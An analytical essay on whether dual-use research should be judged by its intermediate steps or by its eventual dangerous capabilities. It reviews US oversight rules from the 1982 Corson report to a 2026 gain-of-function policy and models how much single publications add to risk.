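# Whether dual-use research should be judged by its intermediate steps or by its eventual capabilities

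## What a step is, what a capability is, and why the choice matters

Dual-use research has legitimate aims, but someone could also use its results to cause serious harm. The standard examples come from nuclear physics and the life sciences, and more recently from work on large AI models. Scientists decide what to study, funders what to pay for, journals what to print and governments what to allow. Most of them decide without formal rules. According to *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (2026), fewer than 25 countries maintain an official framework for overseeing the most worrying life-science research. Much dual-use research is harmless as it stands and worries people only because of what it might make possible. Whoever decides on it has to choose whether to judge it by what it is now or by what it may lead to.

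Judging research by its intermediate steps can lead to a different decision than judging it by its eventual capabilities. Suppose a weapon that nobody can yet build requires four separate advances, and a university laboratory achieves one of them, a way to bond two materials that had never held together before. Surgeons want the bond for implants, and the laboratory wants to publish the full method. One reviewer considers only the bond, which is useful and harmless in itself, and approves publication. Another refuses because publication would give anyone who reads the journal one of the four advances needed to build the weapon.

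The reviewers agree on the facts about the bond and the weapon but disagree about which facts should count. The bond is an *intermediate result*, meaning a finding, method, tool or model that is not itself a dangerous capability but could be a step towards one. The *eventual capability* is the power to cause large-scale harm that someone would have once all the needed steps were complete. The reviewer who approves is judging by the step, or the immediate risks and benefits of the work itself, while the reviewer who refuses is judging by the most dangerous capability the work can be expected to help bring about.

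### Two senses of "dual use"

The term "dual-use" is older than this disagreement. In export control, where governments decide which goods may leave a country, a dual-use item is one with both civilian and military applications. In a letter in Issues in Science and Technology's *Forum* (2018), Jonathan Moreno, an ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, dates a change of meaning to 2001, when researchers in Australia inadvertently made an extremely lethal mouse virus. The contrast between civilian and military uses then became one between benign and malign uses, by his account. *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), an influential US report from the National Research Council, uses the term in this newer sense to mean that the same technologies can serve human betterment or bioterrorism.

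As Moreno points out, the two senses do not coincide. An army that treats its soldiers' trauma with a psychoactive drug is using the drug for a purpose that is both military and good. A highly lethal virus has obvious malign uses but makes a poor weapon for most armies because nobody can control it after release, though that might not deter an apocalyptic cult.

The dispute over steps and capabilities concerns the newer sense of "dual use", which contrasts beneficial and harmful uses. An export official classifies an object that already exists and is about to cross a border. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* describes how, with the newer sense, concern moved from technologies to research, and it is often unclear what research will produce.

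Taken literally, the newer sense of "dual use" covers almost everything. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, give the example of the kitchen knife. Every household needs one, but kitchen knives are involved in at least half of knife crimes. They suggest requiring a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. Michael Selgelid, in the opening chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), reserves the label "of concern" for research whose malevolent use could be catastrophic. Official definitions add other tests.

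*The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (Thomas Douglas, 2014) defines the dual-use problem rather than dual-use research. The problem arises when someone is choosing whether to pursue a project that is likely to create or spread scientific knowledge, people could use that knowledge well or badly, and the risk of bad use is serious enough to make it unclear whether the project is permissible. On this definition, the bonding method poses a dual-use problem only if the risk of the weapon is serious now, while three advances are still missing. The two reviewers would disagree about whether that risk is serious, and the definition doesn't settle which of them is right.

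### What there is to judge

A reviewer of "the research" may be judging the laboratory activity, its result, its product, or the capability that may follow. These four differed in the case of the Australian mouse virus. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recounts how researchers who wanted a way to control mouse populations published the finding that a modified mousepox virus killed even vaccinated mice. The activity was laboratory work on a disease of mice. The result was the knowledge that such a modification could defeat a vaccine. The product was the modified virus, which was dangerous to mice. The capability that alarmed people was a smallpox virus that could do the same to humans, which nobody in that laboratory had or wanted. Someone who reviewed only the activity and the product would have found little to object to.

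Much review has been of that kind. Douglas observed in 2014 that research ethics committees examine how scientists do their work, generally without instructions to consider whether anyone could misuse the knowledge. Research without human subjects typically received no ethical review. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, took the opposite approach in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025). Their procedure covers only information, not products, technologies or equipment, and they warn that laboratories are unlikely to find it sufficient.

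One reason to treat products and results separately is that a laboratory can lock away or destroy a virus, but nobody can do that to a published finding. *Dual-Use Research Debates and Public Health* describes controlling access to a published finding as nearly impossible. A decision to publish is therefore much harder to correct than a decision to make something.

The danger of a result is an *information hazard*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom distinguishes specific data, such as a blueprint, from general ideas, and notes that merely showing something is possible can help whoever wants to repeat it. If an editor cuts the method from the bonding paper and prints the rest, readers still learn that the two materials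 can hold together.

Bostrom also describes an "attention hazard", in which pointing at an idea can raise the risk even when the idea is already public, because an adversary no longer has to search for it. A reviewer who judges by capability and refuses the bonding paper can hardly explain the refusal without saying what else the bond is good for. Lewis and colleagues make the related point that when attempts at secrecy come late and in public, bad actors learn from them which approaches experts consider particularly dangerous.

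### Accident and misuse

It makes sense to judge the risk of accidents by the step, because accidents happen while people are carrying it out. *When scientific advances can both help and hurt humanity* (Evans and Commins, 2017) cites a 2014 incident at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where an incomplete laboratory procedure left anthrax spores alive and exposed staff to them. A reviewer can judge such a risk mostly from the organism, the procedure, the staff's training and the lab's containment. The danger to an exposed worker doesn't depend on how close the experiment brings anyone to a weapon.

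Misuse is committed by someone other than the researcher, later and usually elsewhere, and usually after further steps. That person also needs other knowledge, money, equipment and practical skill. Lewis and colleagues note that the same information can be hazardous if a rogue state knows it but harmless if a would-be bioterrorist does, since the bioterrorist may lack everything else. No misuse takes place in the research step itself, so a reviewer can only take misuse into account by considering the eventual capability.

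John Forge, a philosopher of science writing in Rappert and Selgelid's collection, distinguishes harming someone from providing the means to harm. He thinks research that provides the means still needs a justification, even if the researcher foresees the bad use but does not intend it. On that view, reviewers should not leave out a later attack just because it is far removed from the laboratory.

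Sometimes the product of a step is already dangerous, so a thief could cause harm with few further steps and a leak could cause it directly. The bird flu dispute of 2011 and 2012 was heated partly because critics feared both escape and misuse of the same viruses. In such cases, a reviewer would find a danger whether judging by steps or by capabilities. The two approaches lead to opposite verdicts on results like the bond, where an accident would be trivial and the only worry is misuse.

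### The case for each way of judging

The best argument for judging by the step is that reviewers can inspect a procedure and a finding but not what will follow from them. Douglas points out that before the work, nobody knows quite what it will reveal, and afterwards nobody knows who will use it or for what. Marie Curie defended pure science by noting that when radium was discovered, nobody knew it would prove useful in hospitals, and harms are just as hard to foresee. Meanwhile, the harm from refusing the work is near and fairly certain, because the surgeons go without their implants. Judging by the step can also still guard against misuse. If every later step gets its own review, the person who reviews the fourth advance will know about the other three and can stop the one that completes the weapon, with far better evidence than anybody had at the start.

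Judging research by its steps may permit everything until the last one. Suppose three more laboratories, in different countries and over ten years, each achieve one of the missing advances. Reviewers who judge by the step will pass the first two as readily as they passed the bond, and object only to the third. By then, three of the four advances needed for the weapon will have been published. The final paper may never arrive, because someone who means to build the weapon doesn't need a grant or a journal and won't submit the last step for review. *From Cases to Capacity?* (Edwards, Revill and Bezuidenhout, 2014) finds the same weakness in real oversight, where local committees that take up dual-use questions one case at a time tend not to consider where a whole line of research is heading.

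The case for judging by capability starts from that weakness. If publication is close to irreversible and the last step may happen out of sight, restraint has to come early. The claim that researchers can't foresee how their work will be used is also less convincing than it sounds. Forge points out that funders very often require applicants to list the useful outcomes of their research, and he sees no reason why applicants could not look for the undesirable ones too. Douglas takes uncertainty seriously but still rejects the idea that foresight is futile. Misuse is more likely when there is a clear route from some piece of knowledge to a weapon, and evidence that particular groups want such a weapon, than when there is neither. *Taking Stock of Security Concerns Related to Synthetic Biology* reports that the German Ethics Council concluded that precaution should mainly govern the most worrying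 research, which in effect leaves it to scientists to show that the work should go ahead. A reviewer could act on this without forbidding the bonding method, since restricting who can read it or delaying its publication might be enough.

But the same reasoning, applied consistently, may forbid most of basic science. Selgelid concedes that almost any knowledge can serve good and bad purposes. Lewis and colleagues observe that even an account of how a common medicine works could help someone get around it, and they find no clear line between purely harmful and benign biological information. A large enough imagined harm will outweigh any ordinary benefit on paper, however many steps away it is. In the invented case, the surgeons lose the bond even if nobody ever achieves the other three advances. Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022), in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use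 Research*, accept that catastrophic uses can sometimes seem to justify censorship, but they warn that regulators may then use overly simple cost-benefit reasoning to rationalise excessive control.

One way to narrow the judgement is to apply it only to *precursor research*, meaning work whose results would be needed for a given eventual capability or would make it quicker to reach. Pistillo and Stix (2024), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose something similar for AI models in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*. They define a "precursory capability" as a simpler skill without which some further action is impossible. In their example, a thief who wants the contents of a vault needs to be a competent locksmith, which takes knowledge of lock mechanisms and good hand-eye coordination. Before any of that, the thief must be able to see or feel the vault.

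All of these skills are necessary, so necessity alone does little to show which ones to restrict. A burglar needs both hand-eye coordination and locksmithing, but nobody would restrict hand-eye coordination. Pistillo and Stix therefore arrange the skills along a gradient, from broad and basic ones to those close to the dangerous act. To decide where concern should begin, a reviewer needs a list of the skills and some measure of how close each one is to the harm.

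## How official rules measure the distance from a result to a harm

For decades, governments have written rules that measure how far a research result is from causing harm. Some rules depend on how soon someone could apply a finding, others on whether someone could misuse it without further work. The newest American rule depends mainly on how likely an experiment is to make a microbe more dangerous. The wording determines which results reviewers see. The United States has changed its wording several times, so one can compare how the same research would be classified under different versions.

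### Time to application

In the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was collecting militarily useful knowledge from open university research. A panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, examined the problem in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), usually called the Corson report. The panel thought that most university research should stay open and that the government should classify a little of it. It also saw a few "gray areas" between the two, where classification was inappropriate but some control might make sense.

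The panel opposed any restriction on university research unless the research involved a technology that met all of four criteria:

- The field is moving fast, and little time passes between basic science and application.
- The technology has direct military uses, or it is dual-use and the research concerns how to produce something.
- The Soviet Union would gain a significant military advantage from it in the near term.
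- Nobody else could supply the information, except friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Work on monoclonal antibodies, identical antibodies made in a laboratory, was moving fast and might soon find uses, but the panel saw no way for it to produce a significant military advance. Aerodynamics had obvious military importance, but it was a mature field that changed slowly. The panel wanted research in both fields to stay open. Its most visible example of a gray area was part of microelectronics.

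The panel emphasized time because it expected applications of basic research to arrive ten or twenty years later, often in unexpected ways, so a government that wanted to restrict them at the source would have to restrict wide areas of science. It also believed that American industry could turn new science into technology faster than its rivals could, so it considered slow leaks tolerable. That second argument suits a race between two armies, where a secret loses its value as both sides develop newer technology. It is much weaker for a capability that a small group could use once with catastrophic results, because a fifteen-year delay would not make that capability any less dangerous when it arrived.

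Under the Corson criteria, the bonding method from the invented case would stay open as long as the other three advances were far off. If other laboratories were about to achieve them, the method might enter the gray area.

The panel also distinguished published science from know-how. It argued that basic results rarely have direct military uses, whereas a manufacturing "recipe" can be very valuable, and people learn recipes by working alongside those who already know them. It therefore proposed light controls for gray areas. The government could bar citizens of designated countries from working directly on a project. It could also receive a manuscript at the same time as the publisher and take 60 days to request changes, but could not order them. The panel had seen no documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused a critical loss of technology, though it did not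 rule out that Soviet agents were trying to obtain technology this way.

President Reagan's administration did not adopt the middle category. Its *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), known as NSDD-189, states that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control, agencies are to use classification. They must consider it before awarding a grant and review their grants periodically afterwards.

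NSDD-189 defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development. The test is therefore what people in a field usually do with their results. How close a particular result is to a weapon matters only if an agency considers classifying it. An article from the time, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, welcomed the directive's opening but found that the administration was trying to regain control through a loophole in the text and its cover memorandum. The directive also allows restrictions set by statute.

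Later administrations reaffirmed NSDD-189, according to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), a review of American policy. But classification is a clumsy way to deal with an intermediate result. The government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, with two exceptions: certain patent applications and information about nuclear weapons. Information about nuclear weapons can become secret whoever produced it, which comes close to judging research by its capability alone. The next set of rules arose in biology, which has no equivalent.

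### The words "directly misapplied"

In 2005 the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside advisers. Two years later the board proposed the category *dual use research of concern*, or DURC, to emphasize that only a small part of biology raises serious issues. Its definition, which the National Academies reproduce, covers research that reviewers can reasonably expect to yield knowledge, products or technologies that "could be directly misapplied by others" to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or materiel. Each qualifying phrase in the definition excludes some research from the category.

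Reviewers must judge research "based on current understanding", so they don't have to predict future discoveries. A finding passes if it would be dangerous only in combination with something nobody has discovered yet, even if several laboratories are looking for it. The same finding could fail five years later, once someone has made that discovery, but by then it will usually have been published.

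"Reasonably anticipated" means that reviewers need some confidence about what the research will provide, but they need not expect anybody to misuse it. It is enough that somebody could. They can therefore ignore evidence about whether any group wants such a weapon, though Douglas thought this evidence should count. The phrase also excludes experiments with surprising results until those results are known, so a reviewer could reasonably have approved the Australian mousepox proposal and then worried about the paper.

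The word "directly" excludes more research than any other part of the definition. If a would-be attacker still has to make a discovery before a result is useful, the attacker is not misapplying it directly, so the bond falls outside the definition as long as the other advances are missing. The exclusion was deliberate. NSABB's *Draft Criteria for Identifying Dual Use Research of Concern* (2006) had stated that the criteria should identify a subset of biological research while doing as little damage as possible to scientific progress.

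The definition does not specify how much further work makes a misuse indirect. Someone who repeats a published procedure is surely applying it directly, but someone who needs a year of skilled development may or may not be. The Corson panel's distinction is useful again here, because a recipe can meet the "directly" requirement when the principle behind it does not.

The words "by others" leave out accidents, because no one has misapplied a virus that escapes when a freezer fails. That gap became important after 2014, when a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories turned attention from misuse to accidents.

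### Fifteen agents and seven effects

The government made DURC the basis of a policy for its funding agencies in March 2012, during the dispute over two papers on bird flu. Officials needed something quicker to apply than a definition, so they added two lists. Research came under the policy if it involved at least one of fifteen agents and toxins, among them the Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and highly pathogenic bird flu, and if the experiment had one of seven effects. The experiment had to do at least one of the following:

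1. make the agent's consequences more harmful
2. disrupt immunity or the effectiveness of a vaccine
3. make the agent resist treatment or prevention, or evade detection
4. make it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate
5. change which hosts it can infect
6. make a host population more susceptible to it
7. recreate an extinct or eradicated agent from the list

The lists were a shortcut for judging how far an experiment was from causing harm. The listed agents are already dangerous, and the listed effects would make them more so, which leaves fewer steps between the experiment and a disaster. A laboratory could also check its work against the fifteen agents in a few minutes. But research on an unlisted agent was exempt from this review whatever the researcher did to the agent, and so was precursor research that developed a general technique on a harmless organism.

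Research covered by the policy could usually go ahead. The researcher assessed the risk and, if necessary, agreed a mitigation plan with the funder. The plan could include limits on where and how the team communicated its results, or a request for voluntary redactions. In extreme cases the agency could refuse or end funding, or require classification. A 2014 policy gave universities and other institutions their own duties, including setting up a committee to carry out the reviews. According to the White House science office, no department had reported using voluntary redaction under the 2012 policy by June 2017. This may be because very few projects needed it or because reviewers were reluctant to request it.

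In 2013, the Department of Health and Human Services added a special review for certain bird flu experiments. One condition was that researchers expected to share the information broadly, since global health would not benefit otherwise. So the department was funding some of the most worrying experiments on the understanding that the results would spread.

The rules came to cover accidents separately. In October 2014 the government paused funding for some *gain-of-function* research on influenza and two coronavirus diseases. Such research gives an organism new or stronger properties. In January 2017 the government recommended that agencies review proposals before funding any creation, transfer or use of enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic. A May 2024 policy combined oversight of DURC and of such pathogens in one document, but still relied on lists of agents.

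In May 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14292, which ordered agencies to stop or suspend "dangerous gain-of-function" research and to write a new policy. In its *Implementation Update*, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, announced that the order overrode its implementation of the combined 2024 policy. NIH also stopped accepting applications for the research in question. The University of Maine's advice to its researchers quotes the order's definition of this research as work on a disease agent or toxin "by enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility".

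### The policy of July 2026

The replacement is the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research and for several kinds of research abroad. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called this the first explicit prohibition on such work.

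The change is only partly the shift from a list-based to a "risk-based approach" that the drafters describe. They dropped the list of fifteen agents, and the rules now cover any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm a living thing, spoil food or damage equipment, among other things. But the drafters kept a list of seven outcomes that is almost the same as the 2012 list of seven effects. The main differences are that an extinct agent no longer has to appear on any list, and that a footnote counts the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules, as a more harmful consequence.

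Research counts as DGOF only if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The first condition concerns how close the research is to one of those outcomes, and the second concerns how close it is to harming society.

The outcome half concerns the experiment at hand, so a reviewer applying it is judging by the step. Research qualifies if it "seeks" an outcome, even if it would probably fail, or if it "achieves" one, even if nobody intended it. To assess a "substantial risk", the reviewer makes a forecast about the same experiment. None of these triggers covers an outcome that another team might achieve five years later using the published result.

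The half of the definition that covers consequences is much broader. The policy defines the consequences as substantial harm to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment, and adds that they "could include an information hazard". This half has no word like "directly" and no time limit, and it no longer matters whether the harm comes from misuse or an accident. On its own, it would let a reviewer consider almost any capability that a finding might eventually support, but it applies only to research that has already met one of the three triggers. A result that makes no agent more dangerous is therefore outside the definition, even if publishing it would greatly help someone build a weapon.

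*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), a newsletter article from a federation of biological societies, describes the approach as centred on the potential consequences of research. This fairly describes how the drafters wanted to replace the pathogen lists, but under the definition itself, consequences matter only after the research has met the outcome test.

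*Potential DGOF* research, the category below the prohibited one, "could potentially result in" one of the outcomes and could have the same societal consequences. A government-wide review body, independent of the funding agencies, checks that each such proposal doesn't meet the definition of DGOF. The researcher must supply a plan with any changes to the experiment that would prevent a DGOF outcome. The plan cannot propose a way to carry out the dangerous version safely, because the policy forbids funding that version at all.

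The boundary between the two categories is therefore very important, but it is vague. The policy defines "has the potential" to mean that experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. It does not define "substantial risk", so it is unclear where a non-trivial likelihood becomes a substantial risk. Experts might disagree about whether research with a five per cent chance of the outcome is reviewable or prohibited.

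The qualifiers also compound. Federally funded researchers must halt work that "has the potential to meet the definition of potential DGOF research". Read literally, this requires a scientist to stop if there is a non-trivial likelihood that the work could potentially result in a listed outcome. That covers much of microbiology unless the consequences clause excludes it.

According to a footnote, reviewers should weigh the potential harm against the benefit that some of this research brings to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs. The definition therefore includes a cost-benefit judgement, although the prohibition looks absolute. A reviewer who puts a high value on a future vaccine may conclude that an experiment is not DGOF, while a colleague who expects less from the vaccine concludes that it is.

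Researchers have to keep evaluating their work as it proceeds. If at any point the work may meet the definition of DGOF, they must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. This partly makes up for the weakness of forecasts, because the team can act on what it has found, although it cannot undo a finding.

### The exemption for work on computers

Purely computational research is exempt from the prohibition, even when scientists use it to design new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. If a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent, the ordinary rules apply. The White House science office is to convene a group of agencies to monitor work that combines biology and artificial intelligence. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes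 the arrangement as acknowledging AI's risks but stopping short of a ban.

The exemption follows from a concern with outcomes in living agents, since a computer design cannot infect anyone by itself. It also leaves the many scientists who work on vaccines and diagnostics free to use modelling and software. But a design is information, which the drafters recognise can be hazardous. If a team publishes a dangerous design and a stranger builds it, the policy does not apply to the publication, and it applies to the construction only if the builder seeks federal money or works at an institution that receives it. The drafters in effect assume that the physical work will remain difficult and visible enough for control to begin there.

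### Three proposals under two sets of rules

Three invented proposals show how much depends on the wording. In each, an American university applies for federal funds for work with no foreign partners.

A veterinary institute wants to alter a highly pathogenic bird flu strain to learn whether such strains could adapt to pigs, so that farmers can be warned earlier. The 2012 scheme covers this work because the strain is on its list and a change of host is one of its seven effects. The institute and its funder would assess the risk and could agree on safeguards. The work might then go ahead, subject to the department's special review of some bird flu experiments. Under the 2026 policy, the proposal "seeks" a prohibited outcome. If that outcome could cause significant harm to society, which seems likely, the government cannot pay for the work. The institute might still get money to compare strains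 that already circulate in nature.

Researchers in a tuberculosis laboratory want to know how the bacterium becomes resistant to a drug that doctors already use. The 2012 scheme does not apply because the bacterium isn't among the fifteen agents, even though resistance is one of the scheme's seven effects. Under the 2026 rules, the bacterium counts as a biological agent and the researchers are looking for resistance, so whether the study is allowed depends on the consequences clause. One reviewer might allow it because tuberculosis spreads slowly, other drugs would still work and the study could improve treatment. Another might prohibit it because a resistant strain could cause a long and expensive outbreak. Changing the experiment to prevent resistance would defeat its purpose.

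The remaining proposal comes from a group that has found a faster, cheaper way to make large changes to microbes and wants to develop it in baker's yeast. Experts agree that the method would bring several dangerous capabilities closer, though each would need more work. Reviewers would pass the proposal under both sets of rules. The yeast isn't on the 2012 list, and nobody could directly misapply the method in its present state. The proposal also passes under the 2026 policy because the work wouldn't make the yeast more harmful and couldn't reasonably be expected to lead to any of the seven outcomes.

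The 2026 policy is thus stricter on the bird flu study and potentially on the tuberculosis study, but no stricter on the yeast method, which might contribute most to an eventual capability. Officials now forbid some dangerous steps that they used to supervise, and the rules cover nearly all agents instead of fifteen. The rules still do not cover harmless steps that lead towards danger. Whether they should depends on how much a method like the yeast one adds, which neither wording requires anyone to estimate.

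### Reactions and guidance

Critics of the 2026 policy have focused on its vagueness. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford University, has long called for tighter regulation of dangerous pathogen research. He thinks the policy could prove either too loose or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. The tuberculosis proposal supports his view, because the same sentence can justify either conclusion. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), other supporters of tighter rules fear that the wording will complicate matters instead of clarifying them.

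Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, goes further and believes the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The policy's text offers little support for that, since it expressly permits work on medical countermeasures. Her worry that it will have this effect is easier to defend. A researcher who fails to recognise and report unexpected DGOF work may lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers say their work is not covered. Avoiding the subject carries no such penalty, so a cautious scientist has good reason to avoid even research that is well within the rules.

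Enforcement of the 2025 order gives some idea of what may follow. 虎嗅网 reports that officials paused 40 projects that year, about half of them on tuberculosis, and also stopped some antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen. Critics considered much of this research low-risk because tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. The pauses show that officials can apply a loosely worded rule very broadly. But no review body existed then to sort the cases, so the new arrangement might release many of the projects.

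Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports a different objection, that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. That would be true only if the prohibited experiments provide warnings or treatments that safer methods cannot. The footnote on countermeasures is meant to protect such experiments, but a researcher can't know in advance how much weight a reviewer will give it.

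The government made its case when it issued the policy, before these criticisms appeared. The federal preparedness agency's summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), presents the policy as a single clear standard that replaces several complex and subjective ones. The agency also states that the policy isn't intended to impede basic or applied research, or its publication. One set of outcomes and one review body are indeed easier to follow than overlapping policies from 2012, 2014 and 2017. But a single standard is clear only if people can tell whether it covers their work, and the most important terms are undefined.

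The policy leaves much of that to later guidance. Funding agencies had until 18 October 2026 (90 days) to set up the review body and until 17 November (120 days) to issue guidance with review standards. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to establish their own review committees. In September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the affected projects as paused until NIH had established its own requirements. A draft NIH published in August, described in its *Request for Comment* (2026), deals with the safe handling of biohazards in laboratories and does not settle what counts as DGOF.

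For the paused projects, the guidance matters more than the policy's date. NIH explained in its 28 July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that the suspension ends once the guidance and the review body are both in place. Projects that officials flagged as potential DGOF can then go through the new review, where someone will have to decide what counts as a "substantial risk".

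## How much one result adds to a dangerous capability

Whether reviewers should approve work like the invented yeast method depends on how much closer it brings a dangerous capability. A result's *marginal contribution* is how much it changes the chance that someone gains a dangerous capability, compared with a world without that result. A dull paper may contribute more than an alarming one that contains nothing new to the people able to use it.

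### Four steps and four papers

Suppose a capability takes several steps, and an attacker's success at one step has no effect on the chances at the others. The attacker's chance of gaining the capability is then the product of the chances for the separate steps. A publication that makes one step easier adds

(new chance for that step − old chance for that step) × (the chances for all the other steps, multiplied together).

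If an attacker must complete four steps, each with an independent 0.1 chance of success, the overall chance is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. A published paper that fully solves one step raises the chance for that step to 1, which raises the overall chance by (1 − 0.1) × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0009. If other people have already solved the remaining three steps, the same paper raises the overall chance by (1 − 0.1) × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0.9, a thousand times as much.

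Lewis and colleagues make the same point without numbers, saying that a "piece of the puzzle" is less hazardous when more of the other pieces are unknown. They add that the hardest piece is the most hazardous, which the formula also implies. If three steps each have a chance of 0.9 and the fourth has a chance of 0.1, publishing one of the easy steps adds 0.0081 to the overall chance, while publishing the hard one adds 0.6561, or 81 times as much.

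Suppose four laboratories solve the four original steps one after another, and a review board stops any paper that adds more than 0.01.

| Paper | Chance before | Chance after | Addition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | Pass |
| Second | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.009 | Pass |
| Third | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.09 | Stop |
| Fourth (if the third gets out anyway) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | Stop |

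The board follows its rule exactly, yet by the time it objects, the attacker's chance has risen from one in 10,000 to one in 100. The third laboratory also has a fair complaint, since its paper would multiply that chance by ten, just as each of the two approved papers did.

Judging by the step partly works here, because the board stopped the series with two steps still missing, which is better than waiting for the paper that completes the weapon. But the board can't restore the safety margin it lost by allowing the earlier steps. If a laboratory outside its authority publishes the third step, the attacker's chance becomes one in ten.

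Real papers seldom solve a whole step, and smaller advances make the problem worse. If each paper in a long series raised the overall chance by a twentieth of its previous value, a paper would add more than 0.01 only once the overall chance had passed 0.2. Starting from one in 10,000, the board would approve 156 papers in a row and stop the 157th, when the attacker's chance was already about one in five. A board that counted everything added since the start, and allowed 0.01 in total, would stop the 95th paper, with the chance still just under one in 100. The two rules give the same verdicts on the four large papers, so counting from a fixed start matters most where progress is gradual.

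The estimate depends on the probability assigned to each step. Suppose the finished weapon would kill a million people and takes four steps to build. If each step has a 0.1 chance of success, the first paper adds 900 expected deaths, which is more than the number of lives a method for bonding implants is likely to save. If the chance is 0.01, the paper adds about one. Hardly anyone could say with confidence which figure is right for a step that nobody has yet taken, so a reviewer could reach either verdict with a plausible guess.

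*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a way to make such guesses less arbitrary. Analysts split a scenario into parameters and estimate each one for a world without AI models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgment. They then estimate the scenario again with the models included, and the difference is the marginal risk. The method should work best for crimes like fraud, where there are many incidents to count, and less well for catastrophic attacks, which are too rare to provide much data.

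### When the steps depend on one another

The multiplication is valid only if the steps are independent, and they often aren't, because people who are good at one technical task tend to be good at the next. Suppose, as an extreme case, that one group in ten would succeed at all four steps and the other nine would fail at every step. The average chance of success at each step is still 0.1, so multiplying the averages gives one in 10,000, but the true chance that a randomly chosen group gains the capability is one in ten. Publishing one step adds nothing, because the competent group didn't need the paper and the others still fail at the remaining three. In this case the simple model understates the total danger by a factor of a thousand and overstates what the paper contributes to it.

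A single result may also help with several steps. If a general method raises the chance of success at each of the four steps from 0.1 to 0.2, the overall chance rises from 0.0001 to 0.0016. That gain of 0.0015 is larger than the 0.0009 gained by solving any one step completely. The yeast method could be of this kind. Lewis and colleagues write that the hardest piece of a puzzle may turn out to be an innovation with broad applications rather than an experimental finding. They also warn that information can substitute for other resources. For example, a cheaper procedure helps an attacker who is short of money, even at stages not covered in the paper.

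If there are several routes to the same capability, solving a step on one of them adds less than the formula implies. The formula also applies only if the same people are trying before and after publication. A paper that makes a project look feasible may attract people who would never otherwise have considered it, which is Bostrom's attention hazard.

The model is therefore a poor source of figures for a board's rules, but it is more useful for deciding which facts a reviewer should ask for: how many steps remain, how hard this step is, whether the result helps with the others, and who is likely to attempt them.

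### What others would publish anyway

Scientists often defend a worrying paper by saying that somebody else would soon have published the same thing. This defence depends on *counterfactual availability*, or whether the information would have become available without this laboratory's paper. If another team would have published it within a year, the paper only made it available up to a year sooner.

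Publishing a result can add much less risk if someone else would soon publish it anyway. Suppose that a result, once public, adds 0.001 to the chance of a disaster each year, and that a board looks twenty years ahead. Publishing it now adds about 0.02 if nobody else would ever find it, but only 0.001 if a rival is certain to publish it in a year. The added risk is this small only if the board can be nearly certain about the rival. If the board thinks there is an even chance that the rival publishes in a year and an even chance that nobody ever does, publishing now adds about 0.0105, more than half of the 0.02.

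The same reasoning also lowers the estimate of the benefits. If a rival would publish the bonding method next year, the surgeons lose one year of better implants when the first laboratory holds back, so the balance between harm and benefit may stay about the same. But the case for a permanent ban becomes weaker, because the ban would deprive the laboratory of its discovery and protect the public for only twelve months. A short delay might still be worthwhile if someone could use the time to prepare a defence.

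It also matters who the "others" are. Lewis and colleagues distinguish a world with a few sophisticated bad actors from one with many unsophisticated ones. The sophisticated few probably know an easily discovered result already or will find it themselves, so sharing it widely does little harm. Many unsophisticated actors would never find it on their own, and publication gives it to all of them. Evidence that another expert team could repeat a laboratory's work therefore doesn't show whether amateurs could.

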